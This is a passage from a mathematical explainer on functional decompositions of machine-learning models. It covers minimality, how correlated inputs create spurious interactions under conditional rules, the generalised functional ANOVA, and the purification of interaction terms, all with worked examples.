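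If the sum is zero everywhere, x1 and x2 don't interact, by the two-input argument in the first section. Conversely, if they don't interact, every super-S term is zero by the theorem, so the sum is zero too. Checking a pair takes four queries at each point, however many other inputs the function has, whereas computing all the terms of a ten-input function takes 1,024.

### A use in approximation

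Rieger and Wendland use minimality to simplify a different problem, that of reconstructing a function of many inputs from a limited number of samples. This is hopeless in general but possible if the function is close to a sum of functions of a few inputs each. They describe the allowed groups of inputs by a downward-closed collection, meaning one that contains every subset of each of its groups.

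If a function has any decomposition that uses only allowed groups, minimality implies that its anchored decomposition also uses only allowed groups, whatever the baseline. There is then no need to search for another decomposition, so Rieger and Wendland can work with anchored decompositions throughout without excluding any functions. With 100 inputs and groups of at most two inputs, the decomposition has at most 5,051 terms instead of 2^100.

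The collection has to be downward closed because a minimal decomposition can include terms for smaller groups that another decomposition omits. For example, decomposing x2·x3 with a baseline of (1, 1) produces main effects, although the product can be written without them. These extra terms are allowed because they lie inside a group that is necessary to represent the function, whereas minimality rules out unnecessary larger groups.

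### A test for linear rules

The marginal and conditional rules remove a group of inputs all at once, by averaging over the group's joint distribution. In general we can't build them from one-input operators, so they fall outside the 2010 theorem. Gevaert and Saeys prove a more general result that covers them. They call a decomposition independence-preserving if an irrelevant variable never appears in a non-zero term. (The name comes from their term for an irrelevant variable and has nothing to do with statistical independence.)

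There is an equivalent condition on the removal operators. If xi is irrelevant to f, and T is any group without xi, then removing xi along with T must change nothing:

P_T f = P_T∪{i} f.

The two versions agree because P_T f is the sum of all the terms whose groups avoid T, and the right-hand side leaves out the terms that contain xi. So the difference between the two sides is the sum of the terms that contain xi and avoid T. If all terms containing xi are zero, the sides are equal.

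For the converse, we let T be every input except xi. The difference is the main effect of xi, so that term is zero. Next we let T be every input except xi and xj. The difference is the main effect of xi plus the pair term on xi and xj, and since the main effect is zero, so is the pair term. We continue with larger groups and find that every term containing xi is zero.

Gevaert and Saeys prove that a linear decomposition is minimal if and only if it is independence-preserving. Minimal decompositions are independence-preserving because, if xi is irrelevant, we can write f as a single term on all the other inputs. This decomposition has no term containing xi, so any minimal decomposition must also have no non-zero term containing xi. The argument doesn't use linearity, so non-linear rules that are not independence-preserving are not minimal either.

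For the other direction, suppose a linear rule is independence-preserving. Again let f be a sum of pieces h_U, where no U contains S, and let R be any group containing S. By linearity, the R-term of f is the sum of the R-terms of the pieces. Each piece lacks some input xk from S, so xk is irrelevant to that piece. Since R contains xk, independence preservation makes the R-term of the piece zero. The R-term of f is therefore zero.

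This proof is the 2010 argument without the algebra of projections. In both proofs, for every super-S term, each piece of f does not depend on at least one of the term's inputs. Both proofs need the rule to give such a piece no super-S terms, and the product formula was one way to guarantee this.

The result replaces a condition about every possible way of writing f with one that we can usually verify by looking at the rule. We only need to check what happens when the rule removes an input that the function ignores.

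This fails without linearity. For example, one rule puts all of f into a single term on the inputs that f uses. The rule is independence-preserving because irrelevant variables never appear in that term. But it isn't minimal, because it gives x1 + x2·x3 a single term on all three inputs. It isn't linear either, because it gives x1 a term on {x1} and x2·x3 a term on {x2, x3}, but gives their sum neither of these.

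Minimality also rules out needless main effects. In an example from Gevaert and Saeys, we start with a minimal decomposition of a function f of d inputs, add d to the constant and subtract 1 from every main effect. The terms still add up to f, and the interaction terms are unchanged. But every irrelevant variable now has a main effect of −1, so the new decomposition is not minimal.

### Which removal rules pass

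The simplest function to try is f = x1, which does not depend on x2. To pass the test, a rule must return x1 when it removes x2, and must return the same result when it removes x1 as when it removes both inputs.

| Rule | Remove x2 | Remove x1 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored | x1 | b1 | b1 |
| ANOVA | x1 | E[X1] | E[X1] |
| Marginal | x1 | E[X1] | E[X1] |
| Conditional | x1 | E[X1 given X2 = x2] | E[X1] |
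| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five rules are linear, so the test determines whether each one is minimal. The trivial rule fails in the first column. The conditional rule fails whenever the average of X1 depends on the value of X2, because it then gives x2 a main effect and adds an interaction between x1 and x2 to cancel that effect.

We can show that a rule fails with a single counterexample, but to show that it passes we need an argument that covers every function. For the anchored rule, if f doesn't depend on xi, then fixing xi at its baseline can't change the output, whatever else we have fixed. For the ANOVA rule, averaging f over the inputs in T gives a function that still doesn't depend on xi, so averaging over xi as well doesn't change it. Neither argument uses anything about the data, so an anchored decomposition is minimal even if its baseline is a combination of inputs that never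 occurs, and an ANOVA decomposition is minimal even if it treats strongly correlated inputs as independent.

The conditional rule can also pass for every function, but only if the inputs are independent, in which case it is the same as the marginal and ANOVA rules. Suppose it does pass for every function. Then the average of any function of the other inputs given xi must equal its overall average, so the other inputs are jointly independent of xi. This holds for each input xi, so all the inputs are independent.

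Gevaert and Saeys list several other ways to remove inputs, and we can settle some of these with the same test. The interventional rule, which causal versions of Shapley values use, fails it. This rule needs a causal graph of the inputs, and it averages the model's output over the distribution the removed inputs would have if someone set the kept inputs to their current values. Suppose a model uses blood pressure and ignores salt intake, in a population where eating more salt raises blood pressure. The rule fails because the average output depends on salt intake when we remove only blood pressure, but not when we remove both.

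Retraining fails for a similar reason. This method removes inputs by deleting their columns from the data and training a new model. Suppose that x1 and x2 are copies of each other in the data and the original model uses only x1. A model retrained without x1 can use x2 instead, but a model retrained without both can't. Retraining isn't generally linear, but minimality implies independence preservation even without linearity, so this failure still shows that retraining isn't minimal.

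### Why the marginal rule is minimal

Suppose that X2 and X3 are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. If we use the marginal rule to remove x3 from x2·x3, we get x2/2, and if we then remove x2, we get 1/4. Removing both at once gives the average of X2·X3, which is 1/2. The operator for the pair is therefore not the composition of the two one-input operators, and the 2010 theorem doesn't apply. (If we insist on composing the one-input operators, we get the ANOVA rule.)

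The marginal rule passes the more general test anyway. Suppose that f does not depend on xi, and compare removing T with removing both T and xi. In both cases, the quantity being averaged depends only on the inputs in T. The joint distribution of these inputs is also the same in both cases, because drawing a value for xi alongside them does not change how they are distributed. So the two averages are equal.

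The conditional rule doesn't have this property. Keeping xi changes the distribution of the inputs in T, because the rule averages only over cases with that value of xi.

Another proof uses the anchored decomposition. Gevaert and Saeys point out that any marginal decomposition is an average of anchored ones, with baselines drawn from the data. If some decomposition of f has no super-S terms, then by the 2010 theorem the anchored decomposition has none either, for any baseline. The super-S terms of the marginal decomposition are averages of these zero terms, so they are zero too. The theorem thus extends to the marginal rule if we apply it to one baseline at a time.

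This second proof also shows that sampling error doesn't create false interactions when people estimate the marginal rule from a limited number of data rows, as long as they use the same rows for every group of inputs. The estimate is then an average of anchored decompositions, one for each row, so it is minimal even with a single row.

Using different rows for different groups breaks the guarantee. For example, the term for the pair x1 and x2 in x1 + x2·x3 is F_12 − F_1 − F_2 + F_∅, which should be zero. If x3 averages 0.48 in the rows used for F_12 and 0.53 in those used for F_2, the estimated term contains −0.05·x2. More rows would only shrink this error, but using the same rows for every group removes it without extra data.

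### How the largest terms give the minimal structure

To get the minimal dependency structure from a minimal decomposition, we list the groups with non-zero terms and keep only those that aren't contained in another group on the list. Two results in Gevaert and Saeys show that this works.

Their Lemma 23 states that every non-zero term of a minimal decomposition is on a subset of some group in the minimal structure. Suppose S is not a subset of any group in the minimal structure. Then the sum that uses those groups has no super-S terms. A minimal decomposition must have none either, so its term on S is zero.

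The term on each group of the minimal structure is also non-zero (Proposition 24). Let S be such a group. No other group of the structure contains S, so by the lemma all terms on larger groups containing S are zero. If the term on S were zero too, f would be a sum of terms that each leave out some member of S. Then the inputs in S would not interact jointly, but the inputs in every group of the minimal structure do.

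The converse also holds. Suppose that, for every function, the largest groups with non-zero terms under a rule form the minimal structure, and that some decomposition of f has no super-S terms. Then S doesn't interact jointly, and no group in the minimal structure contains S. Every group with a non-zero term lies inside one of these largest groups, so it can't contain S either. A rule is therefore minimal if and only if the largest groups with non-zero terms form the minimal structure of every function.

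### Three minimal decompositions of the same function

The table below shows the decompositions of x1 + x2·x3 given by two different baselines and by the ANOVA rule, where each input is uniform between 0 and 1.

| Group | Anchored at (0, 0, 0) | Anchored at (1, 1, 1) | ANOVA on the unit cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 3/4 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 − 1 | x1 − 1/2 |
| x2 | 0 | x2 − 1 | (x2 − 1/2)/2 |
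| x3 | 0 | x3 − 1 | (x3 − 1/2)/2 |
| x2, x3 | x2·x3 | (x2 − 1)·(x3 − 1) | (x2 − 1/2)·(x3 − 1/2) |
| any other group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ANOVA constant is the average of the function, 1/2 + 1/2·1/2 = 3/4. Averaging over every variable except x2 gives 1/2 + x2/2, and subtracting 3/4 gives the main effect (x2 − 1/2)/2. The pair term is x2·x3 − x2/2 − x3/2 + 1/4, which factors into the product in the table.

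In all three columns, the largest groups with non-zero terms are {x1} and {x2, x3}, which form the minimal structure. The columns differ in their terms for smaller groups. The main effects of x2 and x3 have slope 0 in the first column, 1 in the second and 1/2 in the third.

In all three columns, the constant is m1 + m2·m3, the main effect of x2 is m3·(x2 − m2), and the pair term is (x2 − m2)·(x3 − m3), where m1, m2 and m3 are the baseline values or averages. The ANOVA column is therefore also the anchored decomposition at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). This agreement is special to functions that are linear in each input separately. If x2² replaced x2, averaging over x2 would give 1/3, but fixing x2 at 1/2 would give 1/4.

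The pair terms also differ, but only by functions of x2 alone and x3 alone. More generally, if U is a group in the minimal structure, the U-terms of any two minimal decompositions differ only by a sum of functions of fewer inputs. Neither decomposition has a non-zero term on a larger group containing U, so if we set the two sums equal and solve for the difference between their U-terms, every term on the other side leaves out some member of U. Freezing the inputs outside U, as in the uniqueness proof, leaves the difference unchanged and turns each of those terms into a function of only some of the inputs in U.

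So the decompositions agree on the joint part of the pair term. In every column, raising x2 and x3 together from 0 to 1 changes the pair term by 1 more than the sum of the changes from raising each alone. But the term's value at a single point can differ between decompositions. At (1, 1, 1), it is 1 in the first column, 0 in the second and 1/4 in the third.

The zero in the second column follows from the annihilating property, since x2 and x3 are both at their baseline. The interaction is still present, because the term is non-zero whenever both inputs differ from 1. To read the minimal structure from a decomposition, we therefore need to know whether each term is zero over the whole domain, which one prediction can't show.

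## How correlated inputs produce spurious interactions

The conditional rule isn't minimal when the inputs are statistically dependent. For example, let X1 and X2 be standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation ρ. The average of X1 among cases with X2 = x2 is ρ·x2. If ρ is 0.8, X1 averages 0.8 in the cases where X2 is 1.

### Two functions without interactions

The function f = x1 ignores x2, but the conditional rule gives it three non-zero terms.

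| Inputs kept | What remains of f | Term | Term for ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | ρ·x2 | ρ·x2 | 0.8·x2 |
| x1, x2 | x1 | −ρ·x2 | −0.8·x2 |

The terms add up to x1. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the output is 0, the two main effects are 0 and 0.8, and the pair term is −0.8. This pair term is a spurious interaction, meaning a non-zero interaction term on a group that isn't contained in any group of the minimal dependency structure. Here the only group in the minimal structure is {x1}.

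The function x1 + x2 uses both inputs but doesn't combine them. If we keep only x1, what remains is x1 + ρ·x1, so the main effect of x1 is (1 + ρ)·x1, and likewise for x2. The pair term is then

x1 + x2 − (1 + ρ)·x1 − (1 + ρ)·x2 = −ρ·(x1 + x2).

When x1 and x2 have correlation ρ = 0.8, the function f = x1 + x2 has main effects 1.8·x1 and 1.8·x2 and a pair term of −0.8·(x1 + x2). The variance of the pair term is ρ² times the variance of f, or 64% of it, even though f has no interaction between x1 and x2.

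Negative correlation can be even more misleading. If the model stays the same but the population changes so that ρ = −0.8, the main effects shrink to 0.2·x1 and 0.2·x2, and the pair term becomes 0.8·(x1 + x2). Someone who saw only these terms would think the model worked almost entirely through an interaction.

(Both functions appear as examples in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, but some of the printed values are wrong. For x1 + x2 the pair term there is the constant ρ, because the calculation takes the average output at a given x1 to be x1 − ρ/2 instead of x1 + ρ·x1. The conclusion that the pair term is non-zero still holds.)

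### Counting the same information twice

X2 is correlated with X1, so when we keep only x2, the conditional rule replaces the missing x1 with its expected value given x2, which is 0.8·x2. This becomes the main effect of x2. But the main effect of x1 already accounts for all of f = x1, so the two main effects add up to x1 + 0.8·x2, and the pair term has to be −0.8·x2 to cancel the extra term.

The same thing happens in regression. If we regress x1 + x2 on x1 alone, the slope is 1.8, because x2 tends to rise with x1. If we regress it on both inputs, both slopes are 1. Like the first regression, the conditional rule computes each main effect as if it were the only one, and then it adds them up.

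With two inputs, you can catch the error by checking whether the pair term itself contains an interaction. The pair term is f minus functions of single inputs, so if f is additive, the pair term is too. In the first example it is −0.8·x2, which doesn't contain x1.

This check fails with three inputs. Suppose that X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables, that X3 equals X1·X2 plus independent noise with mean zero, and that the model is f = x3. Knowing X1 or X2 alone doesn't change the mean of X3, so their main effects are zero. Given both, the mean of X3 is x1·x2. The conditional rule therefore assigns x1·x2 to the pair {x1, x2} and −x1·x2 to the group of all three inputs. The pair term is now a real product of two inputs that the model never uses. It comes from how the data were generated rather than how the model computes its output.

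### The case for conditioning

Some people want an explanation to include such relationships. If a model uses one input and ignores another that is strongly correlated with it, we may still want to say that the ignored input has an indirect effect. For example, an auditor might ask whether a lending model's scores are correlated with ethnicity even though the model ignores it. Gevaert and Saeys call the disagreement over whether to include these effects the indirect influence debate, and think the answer depends on what the explanation is for.

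For that question, the conditional rule gives the right quantity. Take f = x1 with ρ = 0.8 again, and suppose we know only x2. The conditional estimate, 0.8·x2, has a mean squared error of 0.36, the lowest possible for an estimate based on x2 alone. The marginal rule ignores the correlation between x1 and x2, so its estimate is 0, with a mean squared error of 1.

The conditional rule also keeps the inputs realistic. When x1 is 2, X2 averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The marginal rule removes x2 by drawing it from its overall distribution, so 42% of the draws fall below −0.2, more than three conditional standard deviations under the conditional average of 1.6.

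This can matter a lot for a fitted model. Suppose a model returns x1 but adds 10 whenever x1 and x2 differ by more than 3. With ρ = 0.8, only about two cases in a million trigger the jump. But at x1 = 2, 16% of the marginal rule's draws trigger it, so the main effect of x1 there is 3.6 instead of 2. The model does have this interaction, so a minimal decomposition has to include it, but someone who cares only about realistic cases would not want it to distort the main effect of x1.

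I don't think these arguments justify the conditional interaction terms, though. They support the averages that remain after removing inputs, such as 0.8·x2, which have a clear meaning in terms of prediction. The pair term −0.8·x2 has no such meaning and appears only because we subtract overlapping averages from one another. We can therefore use the averages without treating the interactions as meaningful.

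### A third way

The generalised functional ANOVA uses the real joint distribution of the inputs but avoids the double counting. It doesn't start from a rule for removing inputs. Instead, it puts a condition on the terms, called hierarchical orthogonality:

E[f_S(X_S)·g(X_T)] = 0 for every group T strictly inside S and every function g of the inputs in T.

All functions here have finite variance. The condition means no function of a proper subset of a term's inputs can help predict that term. So a main effect must average zero, and a pair term must average zero at every value of either input.

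Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the condition to work by Charles Stone in 1994. In 2007, Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem, in which we choose the terms that meet the condition and whose sum is closest to f. He also named the method.

For f = x1 + x2 with correlated normal inputs, the terms x1 and x2 meet the condition because both have mean zero, and a pair term of zero meets it trivially. These terms sum to f, so they form a valid decomposition with no interaction. The correlation between x1 and x2 is allowed because only terms for nested groups of inputs have to be orthogonal, and neither input's group lies inside the other's. Ordinary ANOVA for independent inputs makes all the terms orthogonal to one another.

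The conditional decomposition of the same function violates the condition because its pair term, −0.8·(x1 + x2), is correlated with x1 (their product averages −1.44). A function of x1 alone could predict part of the pair term, so that part belongs in the main effect of x1.

For two inputs, the method is like a regression on both inputs at once, with curves in place of straight lines. It finds a function of x1 and a function of x2 whose sum best approximates f over the data, and assigns the remainder to the pair term. In the example with the jump, two cases in a million hardly affect the best fit, so the main effect of x1 stays close to x1 over realistic values and the jump appears in the pair term.

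### When there is only one answer

If X1 always equals X2, hierarchical orthogonality doesn't determine whether f = x1 is a main effect of x1 or of x2. The decomposition is therefore unique only if the inputs aren't too strongly dependent, and researchers have proved uniqueness under different conditions.

Ferrere and colleagues state Hooker's theorem for inputs that lie in a box and have a joint density between two positive constants, so no combination of inputs in the box is impossible or arbitrarily rare.

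Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2012), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, assume a weaker condition. For every way of splitting the inputs into two groups, the joint density must be at least a fixed positive number M times the product of the two groups' densities, with all densities taken relative to some product distribution. A combination of input values can therefore be rarer than it would be if the groups were independent, but by a factor of at most 1/M.

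Correlated normal variables don't meet this condition. With ρ = 0.8, the joint density at x1 = 3 and x2 = −3 is about 4·10⁻¹⁶ times the product of the separate densities, and the ratio falls towards zero further out. Replacing 1% of the cases with draws from two independent normal variables of variance 2 would meet the condition, by a criterion that Chastaing and colleagues give for mixtures of normal distributions.

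*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) replaces the limits on the density with two other conditions. The first rules out perfect functional dependence. If we can compute a quantity from either of two groups of inputs, we must also be able to compute it from the inputs that the groups share. This fails if X1 = X2, because we can compute X1 from either {X1} or {X2}, and these groups share no inputs.

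The second condition concerns maximal correlation, the largest correlation that any function of one group can have with any function of another. Il Idrissi and colleagues remove what the groups have in common, then build a matrix with a row for every group, ones on the diagonal, and the negatives of the remaining maximal correlations elsewhere. The condition is that this matrix is positive definite. For two normal variables, the only non-zero maximal correlation in the matrix is the absolute value of ρ, so the condition holds unless ρ is 1 or −1. This covers both examples at the start of this section.

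The second condition is stricter with more inputs. If three normal inputs all have pairwise correlations of at least 0.5, the matrix is no longer positive definite, so the theorem doesn't apply. Uniqueness may still hold, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

### Whether uniqueness makes it minimal

The generalised functional ANOVA is minimal because it is both unique and hierarchically orthogonal. Uniqueness alone is not enough, since the conditional and trivial decompositions are also unique for each function but need not be minimal.

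Suppose f doesn't use xi. Then we can decompose f as a function of the other inputs alone. The condition on each term involves only the distribution of that term's own inputs, so the terms still meet the condition when we put xi back on the list of inputs. If only one decomposition is valid, it must be this one, and xi appears in none of its terms.

The decomposition is also linear. If we add the terms of two functions' decompositions group by group, the resulting terms meet the condition and add up to the sum of the functions, so by uniqueness they form the decomposition of that sum. The decomposition is therefore minimal by the criterion for linear rules in the previous section.

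This argument requires functions of any subset of the inputs to have a decomposition. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, every function of a group of inputs is a sum of terms on subsets of that group. They also show that the conditional formula gives these terms for every function only if all the inputs are independent.

These theorems, however, treat two functions as the same if they differ only on input combinations with probability zero, whereas the minimal dependency structure depends on a function's values at every point of the product domain. The difference hardly matters for continuous functions of inputs whose joint density is positive throughout a box, but it can matter a great deal for categorical inputs.

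### An explicit formula for categorical inputs

Until recently, finding the terms meant solving an optimisation problem or a system of equations for each case. Even for two yes/no inputs, Il Idrissi and colleagues used a computer algebra program to solve 13 equations in 13 unknowns. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit building blocks for the terms.

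Let p be the probability of each combination of two yes/no inputs, x1 and x2. The building block for the pair equals 1/p when the inputs are the same and −1/p when they differ. When we multiply it by any function of x1 and take the average, dividing by p cancels the probabilities. The function's value at each x1 is then added once and subtracted once, so the average is zero. The same is true for any function of x2.

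We can now write down the pair term directly. Main effects and constants cancel in the alternating sum f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), so the pair term must have the same alternating sum as f. This gives

pair term = building block × (alternating sum of f) / (sum of 1/p over the four combinations).

The pair term is therefore zero exactly when f has no interaction, however strongly the inputs are correlated.

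For x1·x2, the alternating sum is 1. If each matching combination of inputs has probability 0.4 and each of the others has probability 0.1, the sum of 1/p over the four combinations is 25. The pair term is then 2.5/25 = 0.1 when the inputs match and −10/25 = −0.4 when they differ. If the inputs were independent and all four combinations equally likely, it would be 0.25 and −0.25. Correlation changes the size of the pair term and makes it largest on the rare combinations, but it can't create a pair term in a function that has none under independence.

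For inputs with more categories, the building blocks compare each category with the final one in the same way. There are as many building blocks as combinations of categories, and their coefficients solve a linear system. Ferrere and colleagues recommend solving it exactly only up to about 10,000 combinations. Decomposing a random forest that evaluates cars, with 1,728 combinations, and computing its Shapley values took 0.5 seconds on a MacBook. The same calculation for a neural network with 12,960 combinations took 54 seconds. Every combination is equally common in both datasets, so these runs don't test the method on correlated inputs.

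### Continuous inputs

In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues extend the idea to continuous inputs in a box, with a joint density between two positive constants. The building blocks for a group of inputs are now infinitely many products of Legendre polynomials, each divided by the group's joint density. Legendre polynomials are orthogonal under a uniform distribution. The main theorem shows that every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in these building blocks, and that small changes in the coefficients change the function only slightly.

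To apply this to data, they rescale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1, estimate the densities, and fit the coefficients by least squares. They keep only main effects and pair terms, and use polynomials up to degree 10.

They first try a function whose terms they know, with three correlated inputs, the third of which is irrelevant. Their estimate of the third input's main effect is close to zero, as it should be. But the pairwise correlations are only about 0.17, so even a method that mixed up correlated inputs would make a fairly small error here.

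They then apply the method to models fitted to six real datasets. The table shows the share of each model's output variance that the terms reproduce.

| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 17,379 | 8 | 0.92 (with pairs) | 0.91 (with pairs) |
| California housing | 20,640 | 8 | 0.86 (with pairs) | 0.88 (main effects) |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | 0.91 (main effects) | 0.94 (main effects) |
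| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 12 | 0.89 (with pairs) | 0.95 (with pairs) |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.85 (with pairs) | 0.99 (with pairs) |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | 0.86 (main effects) | 0.89 (main effects) |

Much of the 14% of variance missing for boosted trees on the housing data can come from the estimation itself, for example from fitting smooth polynomials to a model that changes in steps, rather than from interactions among three or more inputs. Ferrere and colleagues also decomposed an explainable boosting machine, which consists only of main effects and pair terms. On the same data, the method reproduced only 89% of that model's variance, although there were no larger interactions to miss.

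The estimated terms don't satisfy hierarchical orthogonality exactly either. Among terms with at least 1% of the output's variance, the largest correlation between nested terms was just under 0.1. The exact decomposition is unique and minimal, but because of these small correlations, the estimates have those properties only approximately.

### When some combinations never occur

Suppose a product comes in red, green or blue, and we encode the colour with two yes/no inputs, x1 for red and x2 for green. The combination x1 = x2 = 1 is impossible. Any function on the three remaining points has the form a + b·x1 + c·x2, because three coefficients are enough to match three values. A model can have a strong interaction between x1 and x2 on the full grid, but it is additive on these points because the product x1·x2 is zero at all of them.

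Let f = x1·x2, and let the combination (1,1) have probability 0.001 while the others have 0.333 each. The formula for the pair term then gives 0.991 at (1,1) and values of about 0.003 in size at the other three points. As (1,1) gets rarer, the pair term shrinks toward zero at those three points, and when (1,1) no longer occurs in the data, the interaction disappears.

In this example, hierarchical orthogonality still gives a unique decomposition. Every function on the three points is a sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2, so a pair term orthogonal to all such functions must be zero. In other cases, such as when two inputs are always equal, the decomposition is not unique, and we have to choose how to divide the function between the inputs.

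Ferrere and colleagues choose by going through the building blocks in order, from the constant and the main effects to larger groups. They keep a block only if the blocks already kept can't reproduce it on the observed combinations. This favours simple explanations, but between two equal inputs it favours whichever is listed first.

Their first experiment shows both effects. The function is the sign of x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3, with X3 always equal to X2 and each input taking the values 0, 1 and 2. On the full grid, it has a three-way interaction. On the observed combinations, it equals the sign of x1 − 0.5·x2, so the three-way interaction reduces to a pair term on x1 and x2, and no term involves x3.

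This choice can break minimality. If the model were f = x3, the same procedure would give the whole effect to x2, which the model doesn't use. This is a counterexample to Ferrere and colleagues' remark that an unused input gets only zero coefficients.

Their claim that the building blocks satisfy hierarchical orthogonality for any set of possible combinations is also too broad. The proof relies on plus and minus signs cancelling over a full grid, and they may not cancel if part of the grid is missing. In the colour example, the building block for the pair has the values 1/p, −1/p and −1/p on the three points, so it averages 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 instead of zero. The procedure discards that block, but if each of two inputs has three categories and the combination of their last categories never occurs, it keeps three pair building blocks, each of which averages −1. The resulting sum can still match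 the model exactly on the data, but its terms may not be those of the generalised functional ANOVA.

Missing combinations are normal in large categorical datasets. The next table shows the share of the variance in a model's output that the main effects alone reproduce on the observed rows.

| Dataset | Inputs | Observed rows | Share of variance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 22 | 8,124 | about 1 | 0.3 s |
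| Binarised MNIST digits | 784 | 60,000 | 0.54 | 10 s |
| Connect-4 | 42 | 67,000 | 0.45 | 10 s |
| Dota 2 results | 113 | 102,000 | 0.36 | 23 s |
| Poker hands | 10 | 25,000 | 0.003 | 1.8 s |

The poker result makes sense because the value of a hand depends on how the cards match, and a single card gives almost no information about it. For the digits, where the output is the predicted probability of a 3, adding interactions between neighbouring pixels raised the share to 0.86. This took 10,000 building blocks and 15 minutes.

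On the mushroom data, the output of a model made of 100 boosted trees, each of which can combine up to five inputs, can be written as a sum of main effects with a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵. But the 22 inputs allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, and the data contain at most 8,124 of them. The model may have many interactions on the missing combinations, which would matter if someone used it on a mushroom unlike any in the data.

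## How main effects and interactions are separated below the largest sets

Minimality fixes the largest groups of inputs that get terms, but not how to divide the function among the smaller groups inside them. If f needs a term on {x2, x3}, we can move any function of x2 from the main effect of x2 into the pair term, and the decomposition still uses no unnecessary group.

Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give a short example. The function x1 + x2 + x1·x2 also equals

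−x1 + x2 + x1·(x2 + 2).

The main effect of x1 increases with x1 in the first version and decreases in the second, and a minimal rule can produce either one. Anchoring at (0, 0) gives the first version, and anchoring at (0, −2) gives the second, but with x2 + 2 as the main effect of x2 and −2 as the constant.

Both versions describe the model correctly. Raising x1 by 1 changes the output by 1 + x2, which is 1 when x2 is 0 and −1 when x2 is −2. An anchored main effect shows what an input does while the others are held at their baseline, so changing the baseline can reverse the effect's sign.

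Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that this function can even be written without main effects, as (x1 + 1)·(x2 + 1) − 1. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the pair term accounts for a third of the variance with a baseline of (0, 0) and all of it with a baseline of (−1, −1).

They call this an identifiability problem. All the versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data can tell them apart. It also affects yes/no inputs. Let XOR be 1 when exactly one input is 1, AND when both are, and OR when at least one is. Then

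XOR = x1 + x2 − 2·AND = 2·OR − x1 − x2.

In the first sum, each input raises the output by itself and the interaction lowers it. In the second, it's the other way round.

### Moving averages out of the interaction table

Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as variance in the outcome that no function of fewer inputs can account for. Applying this definition to a model gives the generalised functional ANOVA from the previous section. If we write a pair term as a table, with a row for each value of one input and a column for each value of the other, the term is pure when every row and column averages to zero, with each cell weighted by the probability of its input combination.

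The algorithm starts from any decomposition. It subtracts each row's average from that row of the interaction table and adds it to the main effect for the corresponding input value. It then does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps until all the row and column averages are zero. The predictions never change, because every amount subtracted from the table is added to a main effect.

Take x1·x2 for inputs 0 and 1 with equal weights, and start with everything in the pair term.

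| x1, x2 | Start | After subtracting row averages | After subtracting column averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The row for x1 = 1 averages 1/2, which the algorithm moves into the main effect of x1. The columns then average −1/4 and 1/4, which become the main effect of x2. The main effect of x1 is now 0 or 1/2, so the algorithm moves its average, 1/4, into the constant and leaves −1/4 and 1/4. It stops there because every row and column of the table now averages zero.

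With more than two inputs, the algorithm starts with the largest groups of inputs. It moves averages from three-way tables into pair tables, from pair tables into main effects, and from main effects into the constant. It works on tables with finitely many cells, so it suits decision trees, whose output changes only at the split points.

AND is the same function as x1·x2, so the last column is also its pure interaction. For OR, which equals x1 + x2 − x1·x2, every sign in the column flips. (Lengerich and colleagues call the interactions of AND and OR identical, but they match only in size.)

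### Different weights give different terms

The next table shows the result for x1·x2 under three input distributions. In the middle column, the inputs are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.9. The right-hand column uses the correlated inputs from the previous section, where (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 0.4 and the other two combinations each have probability 0.1.

| Term | Equal weights | Both inputs usually 1 | Inputs usually equal |
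|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.4 |
| Main effect of either input at 0 | −0.25 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Main effect of either input at 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Pair term at (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| Pair term at (0, 1) and (1, 0) | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Pair term at (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Pair term's share of the variance | 33% | 5% | 17% |

The model is the same in every column. When both inputs are usually 1, changing one of them usually changes the output, so the main effects account for most of the variance.

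Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right weights are the true distribution of the inputs, which we have to estimate. They try three estimates: equal weights for all cells, the observed frequencies, and a mixture of the two. But the true distribution isn't always the natural choice. If two hospitals use the same model on different patients, purifying with each hospital's own data gives the model two sets of main effects.

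Purification can also make an interaction look like a main effect. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* describes a case where lower-order terms become dependent on time. Suppose the logarithm of a patient's risk at time t is t·x1·x2, where the inputs are independent and average 0.5. The main effect of x1 is then 0.5·t·(x1 − 0.5), so x1 seems to have an effect of its own that grows over time, although the formula contains only the product. The paper calls this downward propagation. On the log-risk scale, it affects only smaller groups of inputs within the interacting group.

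### How many rounds it takes

If the inputs are independent, the algorithm needs only one round, because subtracting the column averages leaves the row averages at zero. With correlated inputs, each step partly undoes the one before. For the weights in the right-hand column above, the first row step leaves column averages of ±0.16. Subtracting those creates row averages of ±0.096, and subtracting those creates column averages of ±0.058. Each step multiplies the remaining averages by 0.6, the correlation between the inputs.

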